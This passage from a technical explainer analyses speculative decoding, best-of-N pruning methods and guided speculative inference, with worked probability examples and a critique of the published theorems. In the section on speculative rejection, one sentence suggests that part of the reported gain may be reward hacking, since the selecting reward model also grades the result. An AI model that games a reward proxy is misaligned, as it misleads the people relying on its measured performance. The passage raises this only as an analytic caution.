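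Newer methods and tests agree that the speedup shrinks as the batch size grows, but not on the batch size at which it disappears. *EAGLE-3* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports speedups of up to 6.5 times, and still 1.38 times at a batch size of 64. Yan and colleagues put the limit for EAGLE-3 at a batch size of 56. In tests on a coding agent, *AgentSpec* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found a speedup of over 2.5 times for a single sequence, but existing methods became slower than ordinary generation above a batch size of 32. In *Margins, Not Windows* (2026), EAGLE-3's speedup on grade-school maths fell from 1.93 times to 1.14 times at a batch size of only 16.

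The models, hardware and software differed, and so did the amount of drafting, which Liu and colleagues varied in a controlled test. At a batch size of 64, speculative decoding was still faster than ordinary generation when it drafted a single chain of three tokens, but it was slower on every workload when it drafted a tree of 21. On grade-school maths, the tree raised the number of accepted tokens per pass from 2.25 to 2.92, but the target model had to check seven times as many drafted tokens. Yan and colleagues' own method drafts fewer alternatives as the batch grows, and it kept a speedup of 1.21 at a batch size of 64.

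Public services meet the same limit even without best-of-N, because they process many users' requests together. *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (Kong, 2026) infers the effective batch size from the request arrival rate, and its model explains why speedups often shrink as a server gets busier.

Best-of-N also needs varied candidates, so it must sample rather than always take the most likely token, and sampling lowers the acceptance rate. In Leviathan and colleagues' translation test, the acceptance rate for the best draft model was 0.75 without sampling and 0.62 with it, and the speedup fell from 3.4 to 2.6 times. Short drafts can still speed up a small best-of-N on a lightly loaded machine, but by far less than the two- to threefold speedup for a single response.

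### Speculating on whole reasoning steps

Even with unlimited hardware, token-level drafting can speed up decoding by at most a factor of 1/(1 − α), where α is the chance that the program accepts a drafted token. At α = 0.8, the chance that it accepts 20 drafted tokens in a row is only about 1%, so drafting further ahead cannot make use of additional hardware. Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Speculative Decoding with Lookahead Reasoning*, raise this ceiling by also drafting whole reasoning steps, which need the right meaning but not the exact wording. When they replaced more than half of the steps written by a 32-billion-parameter model with equivalent steps from a smaller one, accuracy usually changed by no more than 2%.

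Lookahead reasoning works as follows:

1. The draft model writes several steps in a row.
2. The target model writes its own version of each step in parallel, in each case continuing from the draft model's earlier steps.
3. A verifier compares each drafted step with the target model's version and decides whether they mean the same. Fu and colleagues chose a language model with 7 billion parameters for this.
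4. The program keeps the drafted steps up to the first mismatch, and there it uses the target model's version.

Suppose a draft step takes one fifth as long as a target step. If the verifier accepts two drafted steps and rejects the third, three steps take as long as 1.4 target steps, because the target model starts each step as soon as the previous step has been drafted. The models can also use token-level speculative decoding within each step, and the two speedups multiply. On grade-school maths, combining them raised the peak speedup from 1.4x to 2.1x.

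Lookahead reasoning loses the guarantee that the output distribution matches the target model's, because its verifier judges meaning. A lenient verifier may also let errors through. The reward still plays no part, because the verifier checks whether a step agrees with the target model, not whether the step is good.

Lookahead reasoning does not save target-model computation either. The target model writes its own version of every step, even when the program keeps the draft, and all its work after a mismatch is wasted. Like token-level speculation, the method uses parallel capacity to reduce waiting, so it should compete with best-of-N for the same hardware. Fu and colleagues show that when capacity is limited but allows at least 16 parallel units of work, combining both kinds of speculation beats using either alone under typical acceptance rates. Their analysis does not include a third use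 of that capacity, such as generating N candidates.

### Dropping weak candidates early

Another way to make best-of-N more efficient is to stop generating candidates that are unlikely to win. Two methods of this kind have "speculative" in their names or descriptions, but neither uses a draft model. The speculation is that a response that begins badly will also end badly.

*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) points out that best-of-N leaves much of a GPU's memory empty at first. Each response takes up more memory as it grows, so N has to be small enough for all the finished responses to fit. Speculative rejection starts with far more responses than that. When memory is nearly full, a reward model scores the unfinished responses, and the program drops a fixed fraction with the lowest scores. It repeats this each time memory fills up, then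 returns the best finished response.

Suppose a GPU can hold 32,000 tokens, enough for 64 responses of 500 tokens. Speculative rejection could start 320 responses and halve their number each time memory fills, at 100, 200 and 400 tokens per response, leaving 40 to finish. The target model would generate 68,000 tokens in total, whereas best-of-320 would need 160,000 tokens and the memory of five such GPUs.

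The method depends on early scores predicting final ones. In one example with 1,000 responses to a single prompt, stopping every response that scored below the eventual winner at token 256 would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens without changing the result. That cutoff is only known in hindsight, so the actual algorithm can drop a response that scores low early but would have ended well. Most reward models are also trained on complete responses, while this method uses them to score partial ones.

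The paper's main claim is that speculative rejection is 16 to 32 times more efficient than best-of-N, in hardware rather than time. On AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for testing assistants, best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach about the same reward as speculative rejection on one GPU, with similar waiting times. The reward was measured with the same model that selects the responses, so part of the gain may be reward hacking.

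*TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines pruning with branching. It keeps a set of promising partial responses, has the target model continue each in several ways, discards the weak continuations and repeats. It avoids relying on a reward model built for complete responses by using token-level scores from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With equal computation, its answers beat ordinary best-of-N's 65% of the time at maximum lengths of 192 and 384 tokens, and about 60% of the time for longer responses. An even match would be 50%, so the improvement is clear but moderate.

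In both methods, the target model still generates every token, including those in candidates that the program later drops. In the example with 320 responses, it generates 32,000 tokens before the program drops any candidates, as many as best-of-64 needs in total. Guided speculative inference uses a draft model to generate most of these tokens.

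## How does guided speculative inference combine the two?

Guided speculative inference (GSI) runs soft best-of-N on reasoning steps that a small draft model writes. Before choosing a step, it adjusts each step's reward according to how probable the step is under the target and draft models. If the chosen step still scores too low, GSI discards the drafts and the target model writes N candidates itself. Geuter and colleagues published the method at ICLR 2026.

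### From draft samples to the tilted distribution

Ordinary soft best-of-N can weight each candidate by exp(β × reward) alone because the candidates are sampled from the target model. Candidates sampled from the draft model occur with different probabilities than they would under the target model, so the weights must also correct for that difference.

The correction follows from rewriting the tilted distribution, π_β(y) = π_B(y) exp(β r(y))/Z. Multiplying and dividing by the draft model's probability π_S(y) gives

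π_β(y) = π_S(y) × [π_B(y)/π_S(y)] × exp(β r(y)) / Z

The ratio in brackets equals exp(log(π_B(y)/π_S(y))), so it can move inside the exponential if we divide the logarithm by β:

π_β(y) = π_S(y) × exp(β r̃(y)) / Z, where r̃(y) = r(y) + (1/β) log( π_B(y)/π_S(y) )

The tilted reward r̃ is higher than the ordinary reward r for steps that the draft model proposes less often than the target model would, and lower for steps that it proposes more often. The equation is exact, so tilting the target model's distribution by r gives the same result as tilting the draft model's distribution by r̃. A program can therefore draw N steps from the draft model and run soft best-of-N on them with r̃ in place of r.

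This is importance resampling again, with the draft model as the proposal. If the draft and target models were identical, the log-ratio would be zero and the method would be ordinary soft best-of-N.

The rewriting divides by π_S(y), so the draft model must be able to produce every step that the target model can, a condition called coverage. Reweighting cannot recover a step that is missing from the drafts. Rowan and Khisti call relying on a single draft model's coverage fragile.

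### The three steps with a draft model

Take steps A, B and C from the running example, with β = 2 and a draft model that gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05.

| Step | Target | Draft | Reward r | Tilted reward r̃ | Weight exp(2r̃) | Draft × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.056 | 1.119 | 0.895 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.847 | 5.437 | 0.815 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.347 | 14.778 | 0.739 |

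The last column is identical to the one used to compute the tilted distribution from the target model's own probabilities, and its sum is the same, Z = 2.449.

Suppose the draft model writes A, A, A and B. Each A has a weight of 1.119 and B has a weight of 5.437, so the program picks B with probability 5.437/8.793, or 0.62. With the raw rewards, it would pick B with probability 0.38. The three copies of A count for less because the draft model writes A more often than the target model does.

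Collecting more drafts would not correct a selection based on raw rewards. The selection would converge to the draft model's tilted distribution, with probabilities of 0.61, 0.21 and 0.19, instead of the target model's, with 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30.

### The algorithm, line by line

Geuter and colleagues' Algorithm 1 starts with an empty response and repeats the following until the response is finished:

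1. The draft model writes N candidates for the next reasoning step, independently of one another.
2. The PRM scores each candidate. The target model reads all N in one pass, which gives its probability for each. The draft model's probabilities are left over from writing the candidates. The program combines the three numbers into a tilted reward for each candidate.
3. The program picks one candidate with probability proportional to exp(β r̃).
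4. If that candidate's tilted reward is at least u, the acceptance threshold, the program adds it to the response.
5. Otherwise, the program discards all N drafts. The target model writes N new candidates, the PRM scores them, and the program picks one with probability proportional to exp(β r). This is ordinary soft best-of-N, and the program adds the chosen step whatever its score.

The method saves time in step 2. The target model would need 50 passes to write 16 candidates of 50 tokens each, but it needs only one to read them. As in speculative decoding, the amount of arithmetic is about the same either way, and the time saved comes from reading the model's weights from memory less often. After a rejection, the program has to run those 50 passes anyway, in addition to the drafting.

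Geuter and colleagues argue that GSI avoids the trouble that token-level speculative decoding has with large batches, because both models can generate all their candidates in parallel. They can, but the saving still depends on the hardware having idle arithmetic capacity, so it should shrink as N grows.

GSI's acceptance test also differs from the one in speculative decoding, which has to reproduce the target model's distribution. Suppose the target model gives a step a thousandth of the probability that the draft model gives it. The standard rule, applied to whole steps, would accept that step about once in a thousand times. GSI with the paper's settings always accepts it if the PRM scores it at 0.85 or more. A high reward can make up for a mismatch between the models, which is how GSI can accept long blocks of drafted text.

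The program tests only the candidate it has picked. With drafts A, A, A and B, β = 2 and u = 0.5, 38% of the time it picks an A, rejects it and turns to the target model, even though B would have passed. At the paper's β of 20, this would happen only about 0.3% of the time, because the program would nearly always pick the best candidate.

### What the threshold does to the output

The next table gives the exact output distribution for the running example with N = 4, β = 2 and u = 0.5. At these settings, A always fails the test and B and C always pass.

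| Method | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft model alone | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Four drafts, raw rewards | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Four drafts, tilted rewards, no threshold | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Soft best-of-4 on the target model | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Full GSI, four candidates | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Tilted distribution | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.54 |

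Without the threshold, four drafts do worse than four candidates from the target model, mainly because C appears in only 19% of the draft sets, compared with 34% of the sets from the target model.

With the threshold, the average reward is slightly higher than under the tilted distribution. The output is closer to that distribution than it is without the threshold, but not as close as soft best-of-4 on the target model, because A is now too rare. Whenever the program picks A, it gets a second chance to pick something else, and only steps with low tilted rewards get this second chance. The KL divergence from the target model rises to 0.27, compared with 0.07 for soft best-of-4 on the target model. On the original objective, reward minus the KL penalty, GSI scores 0.42 and soft best-of-4 scores 0.44. Even with unlimited candidates, A would still be too rare, with a probability of 0.13 instead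 of 0.37. The threshold is therefore a practical addition to the mathematics of the tilted reward, and it serves more to raise reward than to match the tilted distribution.

### What β = 20 and u = 0.5 mean

Geuter and colleagues use β = 20 and u = 0.5 throughout, with PRM scores between 0 and 1. At β = 20, the log-ratio is divided by 20, so the tilted reward drops by 0.05 each time the target model's probability for a step falls by a factor of e (about 2.7). A step with PRM score r passes the threshold if its log-ratio is at least 20 × (0.5 − r).

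| PRM score | Smallest log-ratio that passes | Target probability must be at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −10 | 1/22,000 of the draft probability |
| 0.9 | −8 | 1/3,000 of it |
| 0.7 | −4 | 1/55 of it |
| 0.5 | 0 | equal to it |
| 0.3 | +4 | 55 times as high |
| 0 | +10 | 22,000 times as high |

A long step can fail the test even if the target model assigns none of its tokens a low probability. The probability of a step is the product of its token probabilities, so small differences between the two models add up. In a step of 50 tokens, the log-ratio reaches −10, a factor of about 22,000, if the target model's probability for each token is on average 18% lower than the draft model's.

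Conversely, a step with a PRM score of zero can pass the threshold if the target model gives it much more probability than the draft model does. The tilted reward can also exceed 1.

Geuter and colleagues' implementation has some rules that Algorithm 1 leaves out. If every drafted step has a reward below 0.1, it stops and counts the problem as solved incorrectly, because they had observed that such attempts end in wrong answers. This saves time, but it also means the target model can't try to correct the solution when the drafts are worst. Each step is limited to 512 tokens, and each solution to 45 steps with the Qwen2.5-Math models or 100 with the newer Qwen3 models, which write more steps.

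### A wrong step that the PRM missed

The paper prints several complete solutions generated with N = 4, using Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 billion parameters for the draft and 7 billion for the target. Geuter and colleagues chose short solutions to fit on a page, so the examples illustrate how the method behaves but not how often it behaves that way.

In one problem about the average price of some stamps, the drafts correctly find a total of 233 cents for 43 stamps. The draft model then miscalculates 233/43 as 5.488 and rounds it to 5.5. The PRM scores this step 0.998, but the step's tilted reward is only 0.148, so the program rejects it. The target model replaces it with 5.4186, and the solution ends with the correct answer of 5.4 cents.

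The two scores give a log-ratio of 20 × (0.148 − 0.998) = −17, so the target model's probability for the drafted step was about 24 million times lower than the draft model's. Reward-guided speculative decoding (RSD), a competing method that tests the raw reward, accepted the same mistake with a score of 0.999 and produced the answer 5.5.

Geuter and colleagues present this as evidence that the log-ratio matters, and the target model's probabilities did expose an error that the reward model missed. However, the log-ratio covers the whole step, so part of the −17 may come from wording. The drafted step combined the division and the rounding, while the target model's replacement contained only the division. The draft model then wrote the rounding as a separate step, and the program accepted it.

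The rejection also depends on β. The same step would have passed at β = 35, because its tilted reward would have been 0.51.

### Correct steps that GSI rejects

The log-ratio depends on how likely the target model is to word a step as the draft model did. A correct step can be worded in many ways, and the draft model may often use a wording that is rare for the target model. Geuter and colleagues acknowledge that GSI sometimes rejects correct steps for this reason.

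In one problem about a complex number z, the draft model correctly writes z + 1/z as 2 cos θ and solves for cos θ. The program rejects this step, which has a tilted reward of 0.412. The target model then writes the same equations again, adds the value of the angle, and goes on to a correct answer, so the rejection only added time.

In a MATH500 problem about sines, GSI replaced a draft step and reached the wrong answer. The draft model had stated the formulas for sin(α + β) and sin(β − α) correctly, and its step got a tilted reward of 0.231. The target model's replacement got the second formula wrong and reversed the sign of the product, but the PRM scored it at 0.982. The solution ended with −0.09 instead of 0.09. RSD kept the drafts and got the right answer. Of the 500 problems in MATH500, RSD solved only three that GSI failed to solve.

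GSI accepted the replacement because it checks drafts more strictly than the target model's own steps. Sampling from the target model makes a bad step less likely, but nothing else prevents GSI from choosing one when there are four candidates and the PRM overrates the mistake.

Even a solution counted as correct can contain such a replacement, as in a problem about a checkerboard with three columns and four rows. A drafted step that correctly considers only three column labels and four row labels has a tilted reward of −0.706, and the program rejects it. The target model's replacement states that the board has 4 × 5 = 20 squares, and the PRM gives it a score of 0.980. The solution still reaches the right final answer, the only thing the benchmark checks. Geuter and colleagues cite it as a success for repeated resampling, since RSD accepted all the drafts and answered wrongly.

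### Nonsense that passes

The opposite error occurs when the log-ratio is large and positive. On an exam question about which structure the seventh cranial nerve supplies, the draft model writes garbled sentences with words such as "centroid" where "muscles" should be. One of these steps has a tilted reward of 3.062. Since the PRM's score cannot exceed 1, the log-ratio must be at least 41, so the target model gave the step at least 10¹⁷ times as much probability as the draft model did. The step easily passes the threshold of 0.5, and the softmax gives it much more weight than any normal step.

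A draft model can easily assign a very low probability to its own output if it samples a series of unlikely tokens. The earlier steps contain the same garbled words, which may be why the target model's probabilities are higher, though this is a guess.

Geuter and colleagues attribute the nonsense to the draft model's weakness on these questions and note that GSI catches some of it. But the draft model cannot be the only cause. After the program rejected the first drafted step, the target model's replacement also contained a garbled version of "cranial nerve", although the text it was continuing had no garbling left. The PRM scored that replacement at 0.984. GSI still chose the correct option at the end, and RSD did not.

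### Changing β

Geuter and colleagues varied β from 0 to 1,000 on MATH500. At β = 0, the program ignores the reward and picks drafts by the log-ratio alone. The share of drafts it accepted jumped between β = 8 and β = 20 for both the Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen3 models.

The formula suggests why. Averaged over the draft model's own output, the log-ratio equals minus the KL divergence of the draft model from the target model, so it is negative on average. If a typical step has a log-ratio of −5 and a PRM score of 0.9, its tilted reward is 0.9 − 5/8 = 0.275 at β = 8, where the program rejects it, and 0.9 − 5/20 = 0.65 at β = 20, where the program accepts it. If many steps are like this, a moderate change in β moves most of them across the threshold together.

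In GSI, β therefore controls both how strongly the selection favours high rewards, as in soft best-of-N, and how much disagreement between the two models the threshold allows. A developer cannot adjust these two effects separately. At very large β, the log-ratio becomes negligible in the tilted reward, so GSI keeps the draft with the highest PRM score and compares only that score with the threshold.

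A β of 20 gave the best overall accuracy on MATH500, though other values were better at some N. Geuter and colleagues describe it as a balance between the raw reward and the log-ratio. At this value, soft selection gives little protection against a step that the PRM overrates, so in GSI that protection has to come mainly from the log-ratio, as in the stamps example.

### Changing u

Tests with the Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH500 varied the threshold u from 0.3 to 1.5. At higher thresholds, fewer drafts were accepted and accuracy rose because the target model wrote more of the solution, but generation took longer. At u = 1.5, a step with a perfect PRM score passes only if the target model is at least 22,000 times as likely as the draft model to generate it, so nearly every draft should fail and the drafting is mostly wasted.

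When Geuter and colleagues plotted accuracy against seconds per step, the best threshold u depended on N, and 0.5 was best for small N. One likely reason is that a fixed threshold becomes easier to pass as N grows, since the program chooses from more drafts and its pick tends to have a higher tilted reward. Across five benchmarks with the Qwen2.5-Math models, the program accepted 65% of steps with one draft, 77% with four and 94% with 256. Geuter and colleagues suggest letting u vary with N but did not try it.

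They also report GSI's accuracy on MATH500, so those results may be slightly too high. This is a minor concern because they used the same settings on four other benchmarks and on the Qwen3 models without a new search. Rowan and Khisti also adopted β = 20 and a threshold of 0.5 in their own tests.

### Removing the rejection step

Without the rejection step, GSI is soft best-of-N over drafts with tilted rewards. The central identity justifies this part of the method. If N is also 1, the output is a sample from the draft model.

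Geuter and colleagues found that this version was clearly less accurate than full GSI, but the difference shrank as N grew. This version gained the most from additional candidates and was the only method in their comparison still improving at N = 256. They see this as a sign that a larger set of drafts covers more of what the target model would write. This fits the theory, because reweighting can only choose among the steps the draft model produces.

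Rejection is common at small N, although Rowan and Khisti describe it as a guard against rare cases in which the two models disagree so much that resampling fails. With four candidates, the Qwen2.5-Math models needed about 10.6 steps per problem, and the program rejected the draft for 23% of those steps. The target model therefore wrote two or three steps of an average solution, and the draft model wrote the other eight.

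## What do the guarantees for guided speculative inference establish?

Geuter and colleagues prove two theorems about GSI. Theorem 1 covers GSI without its rejection step and shows that the chosen step's distribution approaches the tilted distribution as the number of drafts grows. However, with the settings used in their experiments, the theorem requires about 5.6 × 10¹⁸ drafts per step for an error of 0.1, and the experiments used at most 256. Theorem 2 covers the full algorithm but only limits how far the average reward can fall below that of the tilted distribution. Rowan and Khisti extend the theory to several draft models, which weakens one of its assumptions.

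### Coverage and chi-square divergence

Both theorems assume coverage, meaning that the ratio π_B(y)/π_S(y) is bounded over all steps y that the target model can generate. In the running example, the ratio is 0.75 for A and 2 for B and C, so coverage holds.

Geuter and colleagues call the assumption reasonable because a model that samples at random gives every text some probability, and a length limit leaves only finitely many texts. Their settings fit this argument because they set top-p, an option that can exclude the least likely tokens, to 1.0, which excludes none. With a lower value, the draft model might be unable to write some steps that the target model needs. The ratio of the target model's probability to the draft model's can still be very large, even when it is finite. If the target model is 1.2 times as likely as the draft model to write each token of a 50-token step, the ratio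 for the whole step is about 9,100.

The largest ratio does not appear in the bounds. They depend on the chi-square divergence:

χ²(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y)²/Q(y) − 1

This equals the variance of the ratio P(y)/Q(y) when y comes from Q, and it is zero when P and Q are identical. For the target and draft models in the example, it is 0.45 + 0.60 + 0.20 − 1 = 0.25. The square makes it very sensitive to steps that the draft model writes far less often than the target model. Suppose the target model writes a step 10% of the time and the draft model writes it once in a million times. That step adds 10,000 to the chi-square divergence but only about 1.15 to the KL divergence.

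*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) explains why this quantity matters for any method that reweights samples. Importance sampling is accurate when the number of draws is much larger than χ² + 1, where χ² is the divergence of the desired distribution from the proposal. With far fewer draws, and under a condition on how the weights vary, the estimate of at least one average will very probably be far off. For GSI, the desired distribution is the tilted one, so the relevant value is χ²(π_β ‖ π_S). In the example at β = 2, this is 1.73, about seven times the divergence between the two models.

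### The proof of Theorem 1

Let P̃ be the distribution of the step that GSI chooses without the rejection step. Lemma 1 from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* holds for any proposal and any reward, so it also applies to drafts with tilted rewards, and the rest of the argument for ordinary soft best-of-N carries over. The only change is in the relative weight of a step, which becomes

v(y) = exp(β r̃(y))/Z = π_β(y)/π_S(y)

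As before, the KL divergence is at most log(1 + (average of v − 1)/N), with the average taken under the tilted distribution. That average is now the sum of π_β(y)²/π_S(y), which is 1 + χ²(π_β ‖ π_S). Therefore

KL(π_β ‖ P̃) ≤ log( 1 + χ²(π_β ‖ π_S)/N )

This inequality appears, in different notation, as an intermediate step in the published proof. If the draft and target models are identical, it reduces to the bound for ordinary soft best-of-N.

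Geuter and colleagues then remove the tilted distribution from the formula. With rewards between 0 and 1, exp(β r) is at most e^β and Z is at least 1, so no step's tilted probability exceeds e^β times its probability under the target model. Squaring this gives

1 + χ²(π_β ‖ π_S) ≤ e^(2β) × (1 + χ²(π_B ‖ π_S))

and Theorem 1 follows. The KL divergence is at most ε whenever

N ≥ [ (χ²(π_B ‖ π_S) + 1) e^(2β) − 1 ] / (e^ε − 1)

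### Where the bound becomes loose

The last replacement assumes every step scores 1 when bounding exp(β r) and 0 when bounding Z, but no reward model can give the same step both scores. In the example with N = 4 and β = 2, the true divergence is 0.11 and the intermediate line gives 0.36. Replacing every reward by 1 raises the bound to 1.28, and replacing Z by 1 raises it to 2.88.

The loss grows quickly with β. The next table shows how many drafts the three-step example needs for a KL divergence of at most 0.1.

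| β | Drafts actually needed | By the intermediate line | By Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 17 | 640 |
| 20 | 46 | 181 | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ |

At β = 20, the tilted distribution puts almost all its probability on C, which the draft model writes one time in 20. About 46 drafts are enough for a 90% chance that C appears.

The case where the draft and target models are identical also shows how loose the final form of the bound is. The procedure is then the same as soft best-of-N, but for β = 20 and an error of 0.1, Theorem 1 requires 2.2 × 10¹⁸ candidates, while the worst-case formula for soft best-of-N requires about 1.2 billion.

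### The theorem at the settings of the experiments

Geuter and colleagues measured an average χ²(π_B ‖ π_S) of 1.48 for the Qwen2.5-Math models. At that value, with β = 20 and an error of 0.1, the theorem requires about 5.6 × 10¹⁸ drafts for each reasoning step. For the 256 drafts of their largest experiment, it guarantees only that the KL divergence is at most about 35, which is almost uninformative.

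At the same error, the theorem covers β up to about 1.2 with 256 drafts and up to about 0.04 with 16. With four drafts it covers no value of β, because even at β = 0 the mismatch between the models is too large for the bound.

The paper illustrates the theorem with β = 1 and χ² = 2, which gives about 201 drafts. The reward has little influence at β = 1, where a step scored 0.9 gets only 1.5 times the weight of an equally probable step scored 0.5. Geuter and colleagues advise against using the theorem to choose settings and note that its bound may not be tight.

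The number of drafts actually needed depends on how the PRM scores the target model's steps. If most steps score close to the maximum, exp(β r) is nearly the same for those steps and Z is close to e^β, so most of the factor e^(2β) cancels. For example, if half of the target model's steps score at least 0.95, then Z is at least e¹⁹/2, and with χ² = 1.48 about 690 drafts are enough for an error of 0.1.

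The published results give only a rough idea of the scores. RSD, which tests the raw score, accepted 90% of single drafts from the smaller Qwen2.5-Math model at a threshold of 0.7. If nine tenths of the target model's steps also score at least 0.7, the same calculation gives about 4.7 million drafts, which is far below 10¹⁸ but still too many to give a guarantee for 256 drafts. The actual error may be much smaller, since the example needed only a quarter of the drafts that the intermediate line requires.

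### Why the measured divergence may be too low

Geuter and colleagues measured χ² on 50 problems from MATH500. At each reasoning step, they sampled 64 candidates from the draft model and averaged (π_B(y)/π_S(y) − 1)² over them.

| Models | Mean χ² | Largest χ² for one step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B draft and 7B target | 1.48 | 109 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B draft and 14B target | 3.91 | 155 |

The paper concludes that the χ² divergence is generally well-behaved in practice. The mean estimates are small, but they use only steps that the draft model wrote, and the largest contributions can come from steps that it almost never writes. For example, suppose the target model writes a step 10% of the time, the draft model writes it once in a million times, and the two models agree on the relative probabilities of all other steps. The true χ² is then about 10,000. A set of 64 drafts will almost certainly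 miss that step, and the ratio of target to draft probability is about 0.9 for every other step, so the estimate will be about 0.01.

The large maxima fit this explanation. A single draft to which the target model assigns about 85 times the probability that the draft model does is enough to produce an estimate of 109, even if the other 63 ratios are all close to 1. Whether a sample of 64 includes such a draft is partly luck. In theory the estimate is correct on average over infinitely many repetitions, but a few rare, huge values can account for most of that average. Averaging over several hundred steps reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

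Statisticians have long known about this problem. *The sample size required in importance sampling* contains an example that amounts to counting heads in 100 coin tosses, where the proposal uses a fair coin and the desired distribution uses one that lands heads 70% of the time. The true χ² is about 2.8 million, but in about two thirds of cases, 64 draws would give an estimate close to 1, which is lower than either mean in the table. Practitioners use a closely related quantity, the sample variance, to decide whether they have drawn enough samples. The paper proves that for any tolerance, there is a sample size by which this variance will probably look acceptable, however far apart the two distributions are. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes the same problem for estimates of rare events, where the result can be much too low while the sample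 variance looks fine.

Averaging π_B(y)/π_S(y) over the drafts catches some of these cases. The expected value under the draft model is 1, so a much lower average shows that the drafts are missing something. In the coin example, a typical set of 64 draws that gives an estimate near 1 has an average ratio of about 0.05. The check is weaker for the one-in-a-million step, where the average is 0.9 and chance could explain the difference.

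Another common measure is the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared selection probabilities. It equals N when all candidates are equally likely to be chosen and 1 when one candidate is certain. Sanz-Alonso and Wang show that it is roughly N/(χ² + 1), where χ² is the divergence of the desired distribution from the one the candidates are drawn from. GSI could compute it at every step with almost no extra computation, but it has the same limitation because it also depends only on the drafts at hand.

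### From one step to a whole solution

Theorem 1 concerns a single reasoning step, given the text so far, but errors add up over a solution. If the KL divergence is at most 0.1 at every step, whatever the earlier steps were, the divergence for the whole solution is at most 0.1 times the number of steps. The Qwen2.5-Math models needed about 11 steps per problem, which allows a total of 1.1. With an error that large, GSI could give every solution only a third of its proper probability and, in the other two thirds of its runs, produce solutions that should almost never occur. Limiting the total to 0.1 would take about 11 times as many drafts per step.

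The comparison is also with a distribution that tilts each step separately by its PRM score, which generally differs from tilting the whole response.

A method without a reward model has the same gap in its theory. In *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Emara, Barba da Costa and colleagues (2026) replace the accept-or-reject test of speculative decoding with importance resampling. Their method extends N partial responses by a few tokens each with a draft model, scores them with the target model, and resamples them in proportion to the ratio of target to draft probability. The paper proves that, for one round with independent drafts, the mean squared error shrinks like (1 + χ²)/N. It leaves open how errors accumulate over many rounds, where resampling makes the partial responses depend on one another. In the paper's tests, accuracy stayed within 3% of the target model's, which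 suggests that the accumulated error can be harmless in practice, at least for short blocks of tokens and without a reward.

### Why Theorem 1 does not extend to the full algorithm

The rejection step changes the distribution that GSI approaches. Let q be the probability that a step drawn from the tilted distribution has a tilted reward below the acceptance threshold. With unlimited drafts, the full algorithm makes every passing step 1 + q times as likely as the tilted distribution does, and every failing step only q times as likely. The KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the output then approaches

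q log(1/q) − (1 − q) log(1 + q)

In the example with β = 2 and u = 0.5, only A fails the test, so q is 0.365 and the divergence levels off at 0.17 as the number of drafts grows. For the Qwen2.5-Math models with 256 drafts, GSI still rejected about 6% of its picks. If that share persisted at every step with unlimited drafts, the divergence would level off at about 0.11 per step.

The limit matters little when the tilted distribution almost never produces a failing step. In the example at β = 20, A has a probability below one in a million under the tilted distribution, and the full algorithm comes very close to that distribution if the number of drafts is large.

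### What Theorem 2 proves about the reward

Theorem 2 is the only guarantee for GSI with rejection. It concerns the true reward r*, which the PRM only approximates. Let p be the probability that GSI accepts its draft, and suppose that both kinds of reward lie between 0 and 1. The theorem says that the average true reward of GSI falls below that of the tilted distribution by at most

(1/√N) × [ √p × e^β × √(χ²(π_B ‖ π_S) + 1) + (1 − p)^(1/4) × √(CV² + 1) ]

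where CV is the coefficient of variation of exp(β r) under the target model. The proof compares the two distributions separately on the steps that pass the threshold and on those that fail it. Besides coverage, it needs two assumptions about soft best-of-N with the target model, the procedure that GSI uses after a rejection:

1. The outputs that would pass the threshold have at least as high an average true reward as all the outputs together.
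2. An output is at least as likely to pass the threshold as a step that GSI picks from its drafts.

The assumption about true reward depends on the quality of the PRM. It can fail when the PRM overrates bad steps so much that the steps passing the threshold are worse than average, which is when a developer would most want a guarantee. The assumption about passing the threshold is plausible whenever the target model is better than the draft model. Geuter and colleagues remark that the limit for large N holds without this second assumption.

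At practical settings, this bound is as loose as the one in Theorem 1. With β = 20, χ² = 1.48, 256 drafts and an acceptance rate of 94%, it limits the shortfall to about 46 million, although rewards cannot exceed 1. The 1/√N rate is also slower than necessary for GSI without rejection. The bounds that Sanz-Alonso and Wang review imply that its average reward is within 2(χ²(π_β ‖ π_S) + 1)/N of the tilted distribution's. In the example at β = 2, this limits the difference to 0.085 with 64 drafts.

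The paper also draws the stronger conclusion that the difference between the two average rewards goes to zero. This does not follow, because the bound limits only how far GSI can fall below the tilted distribution, not how far it can rise above it. In the running example at β = 2, with the PRM's scores as the true reward, the tilted distribution has an average reward of 0.54, while the full algorithm approaches 0.67 as N grows because it picks again whenever the first pick scores low. The remaining term in the calculation tends to a negative number (−0.12 in the example) whenever passing steps have a higher true reward than average, not to zero as stated in a remark after the proof. The corrected conclusion is that, with enough drafts, GSI's average true reward is at least about as high as the tilted distribution's.

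A misleading PRM can give the tilted distribution a lower true reward than the target model's ordinary output, and Theorem 2 does not rule this out.

### Drafting with several models

Coverage by a single draft model is the assumption that Rowan and Khisti set out to weaken. Their method draws the N drafts from several small models, for example one tuned for mathematics and one for code. It uses multiple importance sampling, a technique for combining draws from different proposals. A draft y from draft model i gets the weight

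m_i(y) × π_B(y) exp(β r(y)) / π_i(y)

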